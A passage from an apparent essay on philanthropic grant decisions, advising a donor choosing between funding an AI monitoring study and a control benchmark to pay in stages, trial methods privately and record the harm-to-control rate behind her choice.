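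Real pilots settle less than this one does. DiGiovanni also warns that further thought may lead a donor to a project that is clearly better than nothing but not clearly better than what she would have done otherwise. Before paying for a pilot, the evaluator should be able to name a result that would change her grant.

She can keep her options open by paying in stages, with $10,000 now and the rest after the first results. She might also ask the researchers to try a monitoring method privately with one company before they publish it, since they can end a trial but can't withdraw a published method. Delay also has drawbacks, especially if companies will soon make the decisions that the research is meant to inform.

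When she chooses, she should record her reason. In the opening example, where the monitoring study would prevent 6 units of harm and the benchmark would protect 5 units of control, the benchmark is the better choice if a unit of control is worth more than 1.2 units of harm. If she funds it for that reason, she should record the figure and note that lower rates were also acceptable. Other people at the fund can then disagree with her judgement, and she can check six months later whether she is using a very different rate. If her choice depended instead on a guess about companies' behaviour, she should record the probability she used so that someone can compare it with what the companies do.
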